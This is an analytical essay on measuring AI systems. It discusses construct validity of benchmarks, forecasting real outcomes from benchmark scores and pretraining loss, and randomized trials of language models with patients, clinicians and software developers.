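In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to build model size into the analysis. He used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles such as counting objects, detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled items. A standard factor model treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus an error specific to the task. When Kearns fitted one, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and language models with more parameters tended to score higher on it. He suspected that this factor was mostly a stand-in for size.

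His alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets each hidden factor depend on the logarithm of model size. It also stretches the scores near the top and bottom of the scale, where they have little room to change. On a two-option task, where guessing scores 50%, a rise from 75% to 79% counts as 0.32 units on the stretched scale, while a rise from 95% to 99% counts as 1.69.

With both changes, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns interprets them roughly as simple counting and parsing, common-sense judgement, and keeping track of several steps. But he got almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%) when he stretched the scores without including model size. The change of scale therefore seems to have split the general factor, which makes his claim that the factor was really model size doubtful. Model size also can't explain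 all the agreement between tasks, since controlling for it lowered their average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48.

Kearns then tested whether his factors could predict scores on a task he had left out. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an earlier method that uses principal components, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.64). All the tasks were multiple choice and none concerned safety. The study suggests that the number of abilities an analyst finds can depend on a technical choice about scale, but it doesn't establish that language models have these three abilities.

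### When low agreement is acceptable

Some concepts have parts that need not be correlated. Doctors give newborn babies an Apgar score, which adds up five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone. The score can be useful even if the signs are only weakly related, because each matters to the baby's condition. Safety may be similar. A model could keep personal data private and still give in to flattery, and a low correlation between tests of these two behaviors wouldn't mean that either test was bad.

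Desai and colleagues accept this and don't treat disagreement between safety tests as proof that the tests are poorly constructed. But anyone whose test disagrees with the others could use the same defence. It is convincing only if the developer named the parts of the property before seeing the results, and if tests of the same part agree. Even then, two benchmarks that cover different parts of "bias" can't replace each other, so reporting either one as the model's bias score is misleading.

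### Correlation and cause

Correlations across models don't show why a model gets its score. Developers who can afford more training often do more safety work, so capability and safety scores could rise together without either causing the other. Borsboom raises this objection to validation by correlation, and testing more models doesn't resolve it.

Experiments on a single model can test whether a proxy measures the intended property. An evaluator can ask the same questions in two formats and see whether the answers change. For the bias benchmark BBQ, she can swap the names or reverse the question. If the model answers "John" when asked who is strong and "Maria" when asked who is weak, it is probably using a stereotype. If it answers "John" both times, it may just prefer that name or the option in that position. Parrish and colleagues included reversed questions and varied the order of the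 people for this reason.

The correlation between a proxy and the intended property also depends on which models are tested. Models from the same family share much of their design and training data, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten unrelated models. A wide range of model sizes also tends to raise correlations. Scores on two tests may correlate strongly across models from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, yet point to different models as the safest of the three best, and a buyer may only need to compare those three.

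### A version for a small team

Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors, but they have published all their models' answers and scores, so a small team can run its new benchmark on some of the same models and compare the results with the published ones.

Suppose a team has written 300 questions to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It could proceed as follows:

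1. Define sycophancy and list its parts, such as agreeing with a user's false statement and praising poor work.
2. Write every question in two formats, multiple choice and free response.
3. Choose about 30 models from the published data, from as many families as possible. Open models are the safest choice because a developer can't withdraw them.
4. Write down which published tests should agree with the new one and which should not. Include tests of other properties in both formats.
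5. Run the 30 models on both versions, which takes 18,000 answers, and have people check a sample of the grades.
6. Compute the rank correlations, then repeat the calculation with general capability held constant.
7. Read the answers of a few models that rank very differently on the two versions.

The results might look like this (all figures invented, with signs set so that higher means less sycophantic or better):

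| Comparison | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice version with free-response version | High | 0.62 |
| Multiple-choice version with a law-school reasoning test, also multiple choice | Low | 0.58 |
| Free-response version with an over-refusal test, also graded by a model | Low | 0.15 |
| Free-response version with general capability | Low | 0.20 |

Scores on the two versions correlate fairly well (0.62), but the multiple-choice version correlates almost as well with a reasoning test (0.58), so it may largely measure reasoning or skill at multiple choice. The free-response version looks better. With only 30 models, though, the 95% interval around 0.62 runs from roughly 0.33 to 0.80, so the team can't tell 0.62 from 0.58, but it can be fairly confident that scores on the two versions are related.

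The team could check whether the multiple-choice version measures sycophancy by removing the user's opinion from each question and rerunning the test. A model that was agreeing with the user should now give different answers. If it makes the same mistakes, those mistakes aren't sycophancy, and the team should rewrite the questions or use only the free-response version.

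## Predicting outcomes from benchmark scores

A sycophancy test that mostly measures reasoning is a poor test of sycophancy, but its scores could still be useful for predicting outcomes such as how often customers will complain. Forecasters can use the scores without knowing what the test measures, as long as they check their method on models they didn't use to develop it.

### Building the forecast

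The manager who wants to know whether a coding system will speed up her team could work through five steps.

1. Choose the outcome before looking at any scores. She might pick the percentage of working time that a team saves in its first three months with a system. If she tried ten unrelated outcomes instead, she would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one "significant" relation at the usual 5% level.
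2. Collect pairs of scores and outcomes, making sure that both come from the same version of the model and scaffold. Teams that gave up on a system belong in the records too, because leaving them out would make every score look more promising.
3. Fit the relation on some model families and test it on a family left out of the fitting. Otherwise a forecast can look accurate just because the fitting data included a close relative of the model.
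4. Compare the forecast with two simpler ones, a guess of the average outcome and a forecast from general capability alone.
5. Report the error on the unseen families, in the units of the outcome.

Suppose that guessing the average time saved is typically off by 8 percentage points, forecasting from general capability is off by 5.2, and adding the fault-repair score to that forecast reduces the error to 5.0. The fault-repair score then has almost no incremental validity, meaning that it barely improves the forecast, even if it correlates strongly with time saved. The manager can probably skip the benchmark.

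She can also use the error to calculate her risk of losing money. If the forecast is a saving of 10%, she needs 4% to cover the licence, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, that risk is about 12%. She couldn't calculate it from only a correlation, let alone a chart. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) plot scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles against ratings of chatbots based on people's preferences, and argue that the puzzles are a poor guide to the ratings. They may be right, but without a prediction error, readers can't tell whether a forecast from the puzzles would be useless or just imprecise.

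A measure of general capability can be a hard baseline for individual benchmarks to beat. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model. They used a latent trait model, as Desai and colleagues did, but treated each benchmark as a single item and let scores rise more steeply with capability on some benchmarks than on others. They then used the capability numbers to predict METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. The predictions had an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for predictions from the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were worse than guessing the average.

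FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, did even better, with an R² of 0.97. But only about ten models had both FrontierMath scores and METR data, and Ho and colleagues warn that so few points can easily produce very high correlations. They also split the models at random for this check, rather than by family, so a model from an unfamiliar developer might be harder to predict.

### Predicting another benchmark

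A time horizon is a test result, so predicting it from benchmark scores means forecasting one benchmark from another. Researchers often do this because they can collect dozens of score pairs in a few days, whereas measuring how much time real teams save takes months and the result depends on the people as much as the model. Such forecasts can save a lot of money, but predicting real-world outcomes from the second benchmark requires separate evidence.

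*PACE* forecasts scores on four expensive agent benchmarks, using 100 cheap questions for each. A full run of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs about $600 at the estimated price per task, and the cheap questions cost well under 1% of that. The method selects from nearly 60,000 questions in 19 existing benchmarks, favouring those on which models' results best match their ranking on the agent benchmark and those that capture broad differences between models. A regression then turns the answers into a forecast.

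With only 14 models and so many questions, some questions will match the ranking by luck. *PACE* therefore leaves out one model at a time, uses the other 13 to choose the questions and fit the regression, and then predicts the omitted model's result.

| Agent benchmark | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (web research) | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83% |
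| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench (writing software tests) | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90% |

SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error, 2.09 points, but also the lowest rank correlation. This can happen when models' scores are close together, because predicting the average score for every model then gives a small error but doesn't help in choosing between them. The 2.09-point error is impressive only if predicting the average would have given a much larger one.

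The test is also easier than one on unseen model families. The 14 models include Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Kimi K2 and K2.5, and MiniMax M2.1 and M2.5, so the forecast for one version could rely on the other. *PACE* acknowledges that errors may be larger for models with a different architecture or training method, and recommends updating the set of models periodically.

Of the 100 questions chosen to predict SWE-bench Verified scores, 65 tested image understanding, although the benchmark involves only text. Nearly all the models could answer the simple coding questions, so picture puzzles distinguished between them better. Choosing questions this way is fine for prediction, but it doesn't show that repairing code requires vision.

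Even a perfect forecast of a SWE-bench Verified score would predict only how many repairs pass the tests. In METR's study, maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the pass rate, after adjusting for how often they rejected human work. That gap is more than ten times the error in predicting the pass rate, and a manager who cares about mergeable code would need to add it to her uncertainty.

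### Forecasts from pretraining loss

Developers can also forecast benchmark scores from pretraining loss, which they track anyway. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Its perplexity, *e* raised to the power of the loss, is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

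*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' models. OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist, published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. These rates are equivalent to perplexity falling by about 2% a year at first and about 14% a year since.

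A common way to turn loss into a task score is to fit an S-shaped curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) states the two assumptions behind this method: that average loss contains all the information needed to predict every task, and that scores rise from chance to a ceiling along a logistic curve. Take an invented four-option test with a ceiling of 95%:

score = 25 + 70/(1 + e^(10(*L* − 0.8)))

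where *L* is the loss. Cutting the loss from 1.2 to 1.0 raises the score by only 7 points, from 26% to 33%. The same cut from 1.0 to 0.8 raises it by 27 points, to 60%. A developer who has only the early models sees an almost flat line and can't locate the steep part of the curve with much confidence.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fits forecasts to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of a model's training, then measures their error in predicting accuracy at 1.4 million steps, after about 18 times as much compute. This is a hard test of extrapolation within a training run, but it does not test whether the fitted relation holds for another model family.

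The evidence on how well loss predicts task results is mixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Lourie and colleagues in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. It also cites evidence that loss tracks capability across different model sizes and designs, provided the pretraining data stay the same. More encouragingly, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes, trained with several ways of stretching a limited supply of data, and found that their task results all fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. The two papers' findings may be compatible, since these models probably shared more data than models from rival companies do.

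The relation between loss and capability breaks down more clearly with training after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model is at the end of pretraining, but points out that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In the table that Ho and colleagues published, the two models' capability scores are 1.77 and 2.51. By their conversion from capability to time horizon, o3's horizon is about 15 times as long, a difference that a forecast from loss alone would have missed entirely.

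Comparing losses across companies is harder still. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that losses also vary with the data and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Measuring loss per byte instead of per token partly corrects for differences in tokenizers, but not for differences in training data.

### What a correlation can hide

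Many studies report only the correlation between a benchmark and an outcome. Chance alone can move it a long way. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 across 23 models. To get an interval, first convert *r* to a scale on which the errors are roughly normal:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*))

This gives 0.693, with a standard error of 1/√(23 − 3), or 0.224. The 95% interval for *z* is 0.255 to 1.131, which converts back to correlations of about 0.25 to 0.81. The benchmark might therefore account for anywhere from 6% to 66% of the variation in the outcome. Narrowing the correlation's interval to about 0.1 on either side would take roughly 160 models. The formula also assumes the models are independent, so the real uncertainty is larger with several models from each family.

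Noise in the measurements pulls a correlation towards zero. If the true correlation is 0.8, the benchmark's reliability is 0.9 and the outcome's is 0.6, the expected correlation is

0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.6) = 0.59

A reliability of 0.6 is plausible for something like a team's speed, which varies with holidays, staff changes and the difficulty of the work. An evaluator can reverse the calculation, but she should correct only for noise in the outcome, because the manager will have to forecast from a real, slightly noisy score. That gives 0.59/√0.6, or about 0.76, as the correlation between that score and the team's underlying speed.

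A correlation also shrinks when the models are similar. Suppose scores across all models have a standard deviation of 20 points, but the manager's shortlist has a standard deviation of only 6, or 30% as much. If the same straight line and the same scatter around it hold for both groups, a correlation of 0.8 across all models becomes

(0.8 × 0.3)/√(1 − 0.8² + 0.8² × 0.3²) = 0.37

on the shortlist. The forecasts haven't become any less accurate in minutes or percentage points. But the shortlisted systems also differ less in their outcomes, so guessing the average works nearly as well. Across all models the benchmark makes the typical error 40% smaller than guessing does, and on the shortlist only about 7% smaller.

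Together, the noise and the narrow range reduce the correlation from 0.8 to about 0.21. A low correlation among a few leading models is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark can't predict anything.

### Four commonsense tests and eight other tasks

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) followed most of the five steps. They gave 23 open models from six families four well-known commonsense tests. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell which person or thing an ambiguous word refers to, and HellaSwag tests whether it can tell how an everyday scene is likely to continue. Social IQA covers social situations, and Physical IQA covers the use of objects. They also ran revised versions of all four tests, two with reworded questions and two with faulty questions removed. They then tried to predict the models' results on eight other tasks, such as recognizing indirect requests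 and working out what a character in a story wrongly believes.

Their baseline for general ability combined model size with three tests, one of grammar, one of mathematics and logic, and one of science. They fitted the forecast on five model families and predicted the result for every model in the sixth, repeating this until each family had been the one predicted. The table gives R² for the best forecast that included commonsense scores. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall and weights every answer category equally, however rare.

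| Task | R² for accuracy | R² for macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs (what a character thinks is true) | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TRIP (tracking physical changes in a story) | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Presupposition (what a sentence takes for granted) | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Implicature; Indirect Requests | No better than the average | Positive |
| TimeDial (timing in a conversation) | Positive | Not meaningful |
| CEI (speakers' emotions and intentions); SARC7 (sarcasm) | Negative | Negative |

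A negative R² means the forecast did worse than guessing the average. The commonsense tests were clearly useful for only two or three of the eight tasks, and even for False Beliefs, the forecast's typical error was only about 28% smaller than the error from guessing the average.

Adding commonsense scores to the baseline raised R² for accuracy on False Beliefs by 0.77, from about −0.28 to about 0.49. Much of that gain came from correcting a baseline forecast that was worse than predicting the mean every time. If the baseline had used a better measure of general capability, such as an index built from dozens of benchmarks, the commonsense scores might have added less.

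In a second analysis, Gevers and Daelemans held model size, model family and the three control tests constant. No correlation between a commonsense test and another task remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. But with 23 models and that many controls, a correlation would have to be above roughly 0.5 to be significant even before the correction, so the result doesn't settle whether the tests measure anything beyond general ability.

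The rankings are discouraging for someone choosing a model. When ranked by accuracy, the 23 models moved about six places on average between a commonsense test and another task. Random shuffling would move them about 7.7 places.

The revised tests predicted no better than the originals. Three of the four ranked the models much as the originals did. The fourth, WinoWhat, is a reworded version of WinoGrande and predicted worse, with a correlation of 0.35 with False Beliefs compared with WinoGrande's 0.88. Correcting a flaw in a test can reduce its predictive power if the skill that lets models exploit the flaw also helps them with the outcome. For example, a model that is good at spotting odd wording in the options might do better on both an unrevised test and another multiple-choice task. Better questions still help support a claim about common sense, but a developer who claims that a revision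 improves prediction has to check that separately.

The eight tasks that Gevers and Daelemans call "downstream" are all multiple-choice tests, although the word usually suggests practical use. The models didn't write answers. Instead, the program compared the probabilities a model gave to each option. Some of the tasks are also very short. CEI has 31 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 9 points, and nothing could predict it very well. The models date from 2022 to 2024 and have between 1 and 72 billion parameters, which makes them small or old by the standards of late 2026. The study is strong evidence against treating a commonsense score as a general forecast for this kind of model, but it contains no evidence about users. Running the models cost only $65, so a small team could repeat the study with newer models and an outcome it cares about.

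### Predicting the effect of a change

A forecast can work for unseen model families and still mislead a developer about her own model. In a well-known example from medicine, heart attack survivors who had frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these extra beats. Many doctors prescribed such drugs because they assumed that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths.

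The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The extra beats did indicate danger, but the drugs caused harm in another way, apparently by triggering fatal heart rhythms.

Doctors call a marker that stands in for the outcome a surrogate endpoint. In 1989, while CAST was under way, the statistician Ross Prentice published criteria for a valid one. The treatment must affect the surrogate and the outcome, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. The surrogate must also capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. In symbols, with *T* for the outcome, *S* for the surrogate and *Z* for the treatment:

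f(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = f(*T* | *S*)

Once a doctor knows the surrogate's value, learning which treatment the patient received shouldn't change the doctor's forecast of the outcome. In CAST, knowing the treatment would have changed the forecast a great deal. This last criterion is hard to establish, because a small trial can easily miss a treatment effect that the surrogate doesn't capture, and a surrogate that meets the criterion for one drug may not meet it for another.

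For an AI benchmark, the treatment is a change to the model. Suppose that among earlier coding systems, every 10 extra points went with 4 more minutes saved per repair. A system scores 60 and saves 24 minutes. Its developer then trains it to write longer repairs that cover more of the test cases, and its score rises to 70. The old relation predicts a saving of 28 minutes, but users save only 19 because they have to read the extra code. Other systems that score 70 save 28 minutes, so the change has an effect that the score doesn't capture.

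Reinforcement learning improved o3 a great deal but hardly changed its pretraining loss, so the loss did not reflect the improvement. The picture puzzles that helped predict SWE-bench Verified scores would also be easy to misuse. Training a model on them would raise its predicted score, but there is little reason to expect the model to repair more code.

A developer can get better evidence from past updates than from past models. For each update, she records the change in score and the change in time saved, then checks whether larger gains in one went with larger gains in the other. If they did, she has some reason to trust the score for another update of the same kind, such as more training on similar data. A new kind of update needs a direct comparison of the old and new versions, preferably with users randomly assigned to each.

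## Trials with users in medicine and software

In a randomized trial of an AI system, researchers randomly assign people to use the system or do without it. If people chose for themselves, those who picked the AI might be more skilled or more worried than the rest, and this could explain a difference in results even if the system had no effect. Researchers have run such trials with members of the public, clinicians and programmers.

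### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about an illness. Their Oxford-run trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The three agreed on the best response to each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

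The 1,298 participants, all UK residents, each played the patient in one or two scenarios. The study randomly assigned them to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the models received the whole scenario and answered alone, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best response about as often as the people using models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people using a model named a relevant condition, that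 ratio would mean about 47% of the control group did.

With 600 responses in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 5.6 percentage points. The trial therefore rules out that these models greatly improved people's choice of response, but they may have improved it by a few points. Llama 3 on its own chose the best response 48.8% of the time, so even someone who followed its advice perfectly would have done only moderately well.

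### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see roughly where the models' knowledge went missing.

| A relevant condition appears in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
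| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The average score fell by about 26 points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the final answer. Of the three models, Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation. The margins of error overlap, so this may be chance, but a buyer would have had little reason to trust a ranking based on the solo scores.

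To explain the losses, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. One recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. When two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly sent to emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

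Participants were also poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than the roughly 34% expected from picking suggestions at random.

Part of the drop may come from the scoring. An answer counts as a success if it contains at least one relevant condition, so people who list only one or two conditions have fewer chances to be right. This could explain the control group's advantage only if its members wrote longer lists.

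### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and compared the models' accuracy with participants' results on the matching scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%. In several cases, they scored above 80% while participants succeeded less than 20% of the time. The two sets of results were largely unrelated.

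*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical benchmarks generally begin after somebody has turned a vague or understated complaint into a well-stated problem. A developer who uses those benchmark scores to justify offering medical advice is also implicitly claiming that the model can handle that earlier step, which the benchmarks don't test.

The comparison with MedQA has limits. If the questions were spread evenly, each scenario had about 24, so an exam score of 80% has a standard error of roughly 8 points. Noise of that size would weaken any relation between exam scores and how well the models helped people. The trial also tested only three models, too few to show whether models with much better exam scores help people more. It is strong evidence that a high exam score doesn't guarantee useful advice, but weaker evidence that exam scores are no help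 in predicting how useful the advice will be.

Testing a chatbot with simulated patients at least involves a conversation. Bean and colleagues had a language model play each patient, consult one of the three chatbots and answer the same two questions, ten times for each combination of chatbot and scenario. The simulated patients did considerably better than the real participants, choosing the best response 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

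The simulated patients also hardly varied. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the best response or none did, so the conversations after the first added little information. Real people who read the same scenario made different choices, depending partly on what they thought to mention.

An evaluator could still use the simulation if the scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were also hard for people. For choosing a response, the lines fitted to people's scores against simulated patients' scores had slopes of 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. A slope of 0.33 means that if simulated patients do 30 points better on one scenario than on another, people do about 10 points better. For naming conditions, all three slopes were close to zero or slightly negative. A developer who relied on the simulation could therefore have been wrong about which scenarios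 to fix as well as about the average score.

### Newer systems

Participants took part between August and October 2024, and all three models are old by the standards of late 2026. Bean and colleagues say that newer models will probably do better on medical benchmarks, but that it is unclear whether people using them will also do better. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Oxford trial with newer models, although some later studies address parts of the problem.

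One possible remedy is to have the model lead the conversation, as a doctor would. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13,917 Fitbit app users who had real symptoms, randomly assigning each to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. In the basic version, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, the user led the conversation. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and their accuracy was about 28% higher on average. An answer counted as correct if the diagnosis was among the first five on the list. Whether the chatbot followed the standard questions taught to doctors or chose its own made no significant difference.

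This is good evidence that an interview recovers some of what users leave out. But only 1,228 of the participants, about 9%, reported a clinician's diagnosis to compare with the chatbot's list, and people who see a clinician may differ from those who don't. Breda and colleagues also scored that list rather than what the users did next. In the Oxford trial, most of the loss came after the model had suggested a relevant condition, so a better interview might not reduce that part.

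Doctors are better able to judge a model's suggestions and seem to benefit more from them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 doctors answered 70.8% of case questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a model's help. But when a doctor had been right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer only about 65% of the time.

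The physicians were more likely to follow the model's advice, whether or not it was correct, when they thought a cited source supported it. They adopted correct advice 77% of the time rather than 34%, and resisted incorrect advice 35% of the time rather than 92%. If the citations caused these differences, they would help overall only if the model was right in more than about 57% of its disagreements with physicians, since a 43-point gain has to outweigh a 57-point loss. The cause is uncertain, because physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to say that its source supported it.

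### Microsoft's simulated diagnoses

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. MAI-DxO is a scaffold in which a language model plays a panel of doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes SDBench, a simulation in which a system starts with a short case summary and asks questions or orders tests. Another model reveals a finding only when the system asks for it. Every test has a price, so evaluators can measure cost as well as accuracy.

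EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians working individually scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

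These results support the claim that MAI-DxO can gather evidence and diagnose written cases considerably better than an individual generalist doctor in the same simulation. The simulation is a fairer test of diagnosis than a multiple-choice exam because the system has to decide what to ask. The emergency cases matter too, since a lead on rare and puzzling cases alone might be weak evidence of how the system would do in ordinary practice. However, hospitals normally give cases like the journal's to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft didn't include in the comparison.

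The title of Microsoft's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), suggests a much broader claim. In the simulation, the source of information answers accurately whenever the system asks the right question, and nobody has to act on the diagnosis, so neither of the losses in the Oxford trial can occur in full. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. That would test the first step with real patients, but to support a claim about patients' health, researchers would need to compare what happens to them afterwards.

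To measure how much worse a model does when it has to gather information itself, evaluators can test it on the same cases with and without the full text. *Hx2Dx* (2026) gave seven models 1,000 cases from the journal, once as full text and once as an encounter in which the model had to draw out the details. In the encounters, the best model, GLM 5.3 Flash, reached a correct or partly correct diagnosis in 54.4% of cases. Because both versions require the same medical knowledge, the difference between a model's two scores is more informative than either score alone.

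### Better decisions without better health

Researchers in Kenya measured patients' health directly when they tested AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. According to Michigan Public (2026), the tool used GPT-4o, and clinical officers tried it in 16 clinics run by Penda Health. Clinical officers see patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do. In an earlier study of 39,849 visits, OpenAI and Penda found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

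The later randomized trial measured whether treatment failed within 14 days. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, among 9,691 patients, treatment failed for 2.2% of those whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But reviewers who didn't know which clinicians had used the tool rated those clinicians' notes as more complete, their diagnoses as more appropriate and their treatment plans as sounder.

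Both results can be true because most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, which left few failures to prevent. If the tool prevented 16% of failures, the rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. With roughly 4,850 patients in each group, the margin of error on the difference is almost 0.6 points, and it is wider after accounting for each clinician treating many patients. The trial was therefore too small to detect such an improvement. Its result is evidence against a large short-term benefit, but catching a heart defect in an infant might make a great difference over ten years and none within 14 days.

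### How much faster do programmers work?

The best-known trial of whether AI speeds up programmers is METR's, which ran from February to June 2025. In it, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026). The developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to be wary of surveys. The result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much.

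METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Each developer described a task before starting it, and chance decided whether AI was allowed. METR published the results in February 2026:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
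| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals are consistent with no effect. METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, partly because of what developers said in interviews. It considers the data only very weak evidence about the size of the increase.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to decline.

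Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, so the average saving is 26%. If she withholds half of those 40 tasks from a trial, the average among the remaining 80 is 20%. If she withholds all 40, it is 10%. The trial still assigns the submitted tasks at random, so its estimate is sound for those tasks but too low for her work as a whole. The average falls further, for the same reason, when the keenest users of AI don't take part.

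Abandoned tasks cause a different problem, because the two groups of tasks are no longer comparable even though they were assigned at random. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to the group without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the times without AI look shorter than they should, which makes the benefit of AI look smaller.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit, which seems right for these kinds of selection. Other problems may not bias the estimates in the same direction. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken, and some said that the quality of their code differed between the two conditions.

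The Oxford trial had less trouble of this kind. After assignment, 26, 30 and 25 people dropped out of the three model groups and 20 out of the control group, with no evidence that the assigned group affected dropout. Participants were paid £2.25 to play an invented patient and had little reason to mind using an internet search instead of a model, whereas METR asked professionals to give up their usual tools for half their work. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, and trials in which everyone does the same tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back tasks that suit AI best, but the evaluator would have to show that the fixed tasks represent developers' normal work.

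### More code, but how much more software?

Field studies don't require anyone to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise.

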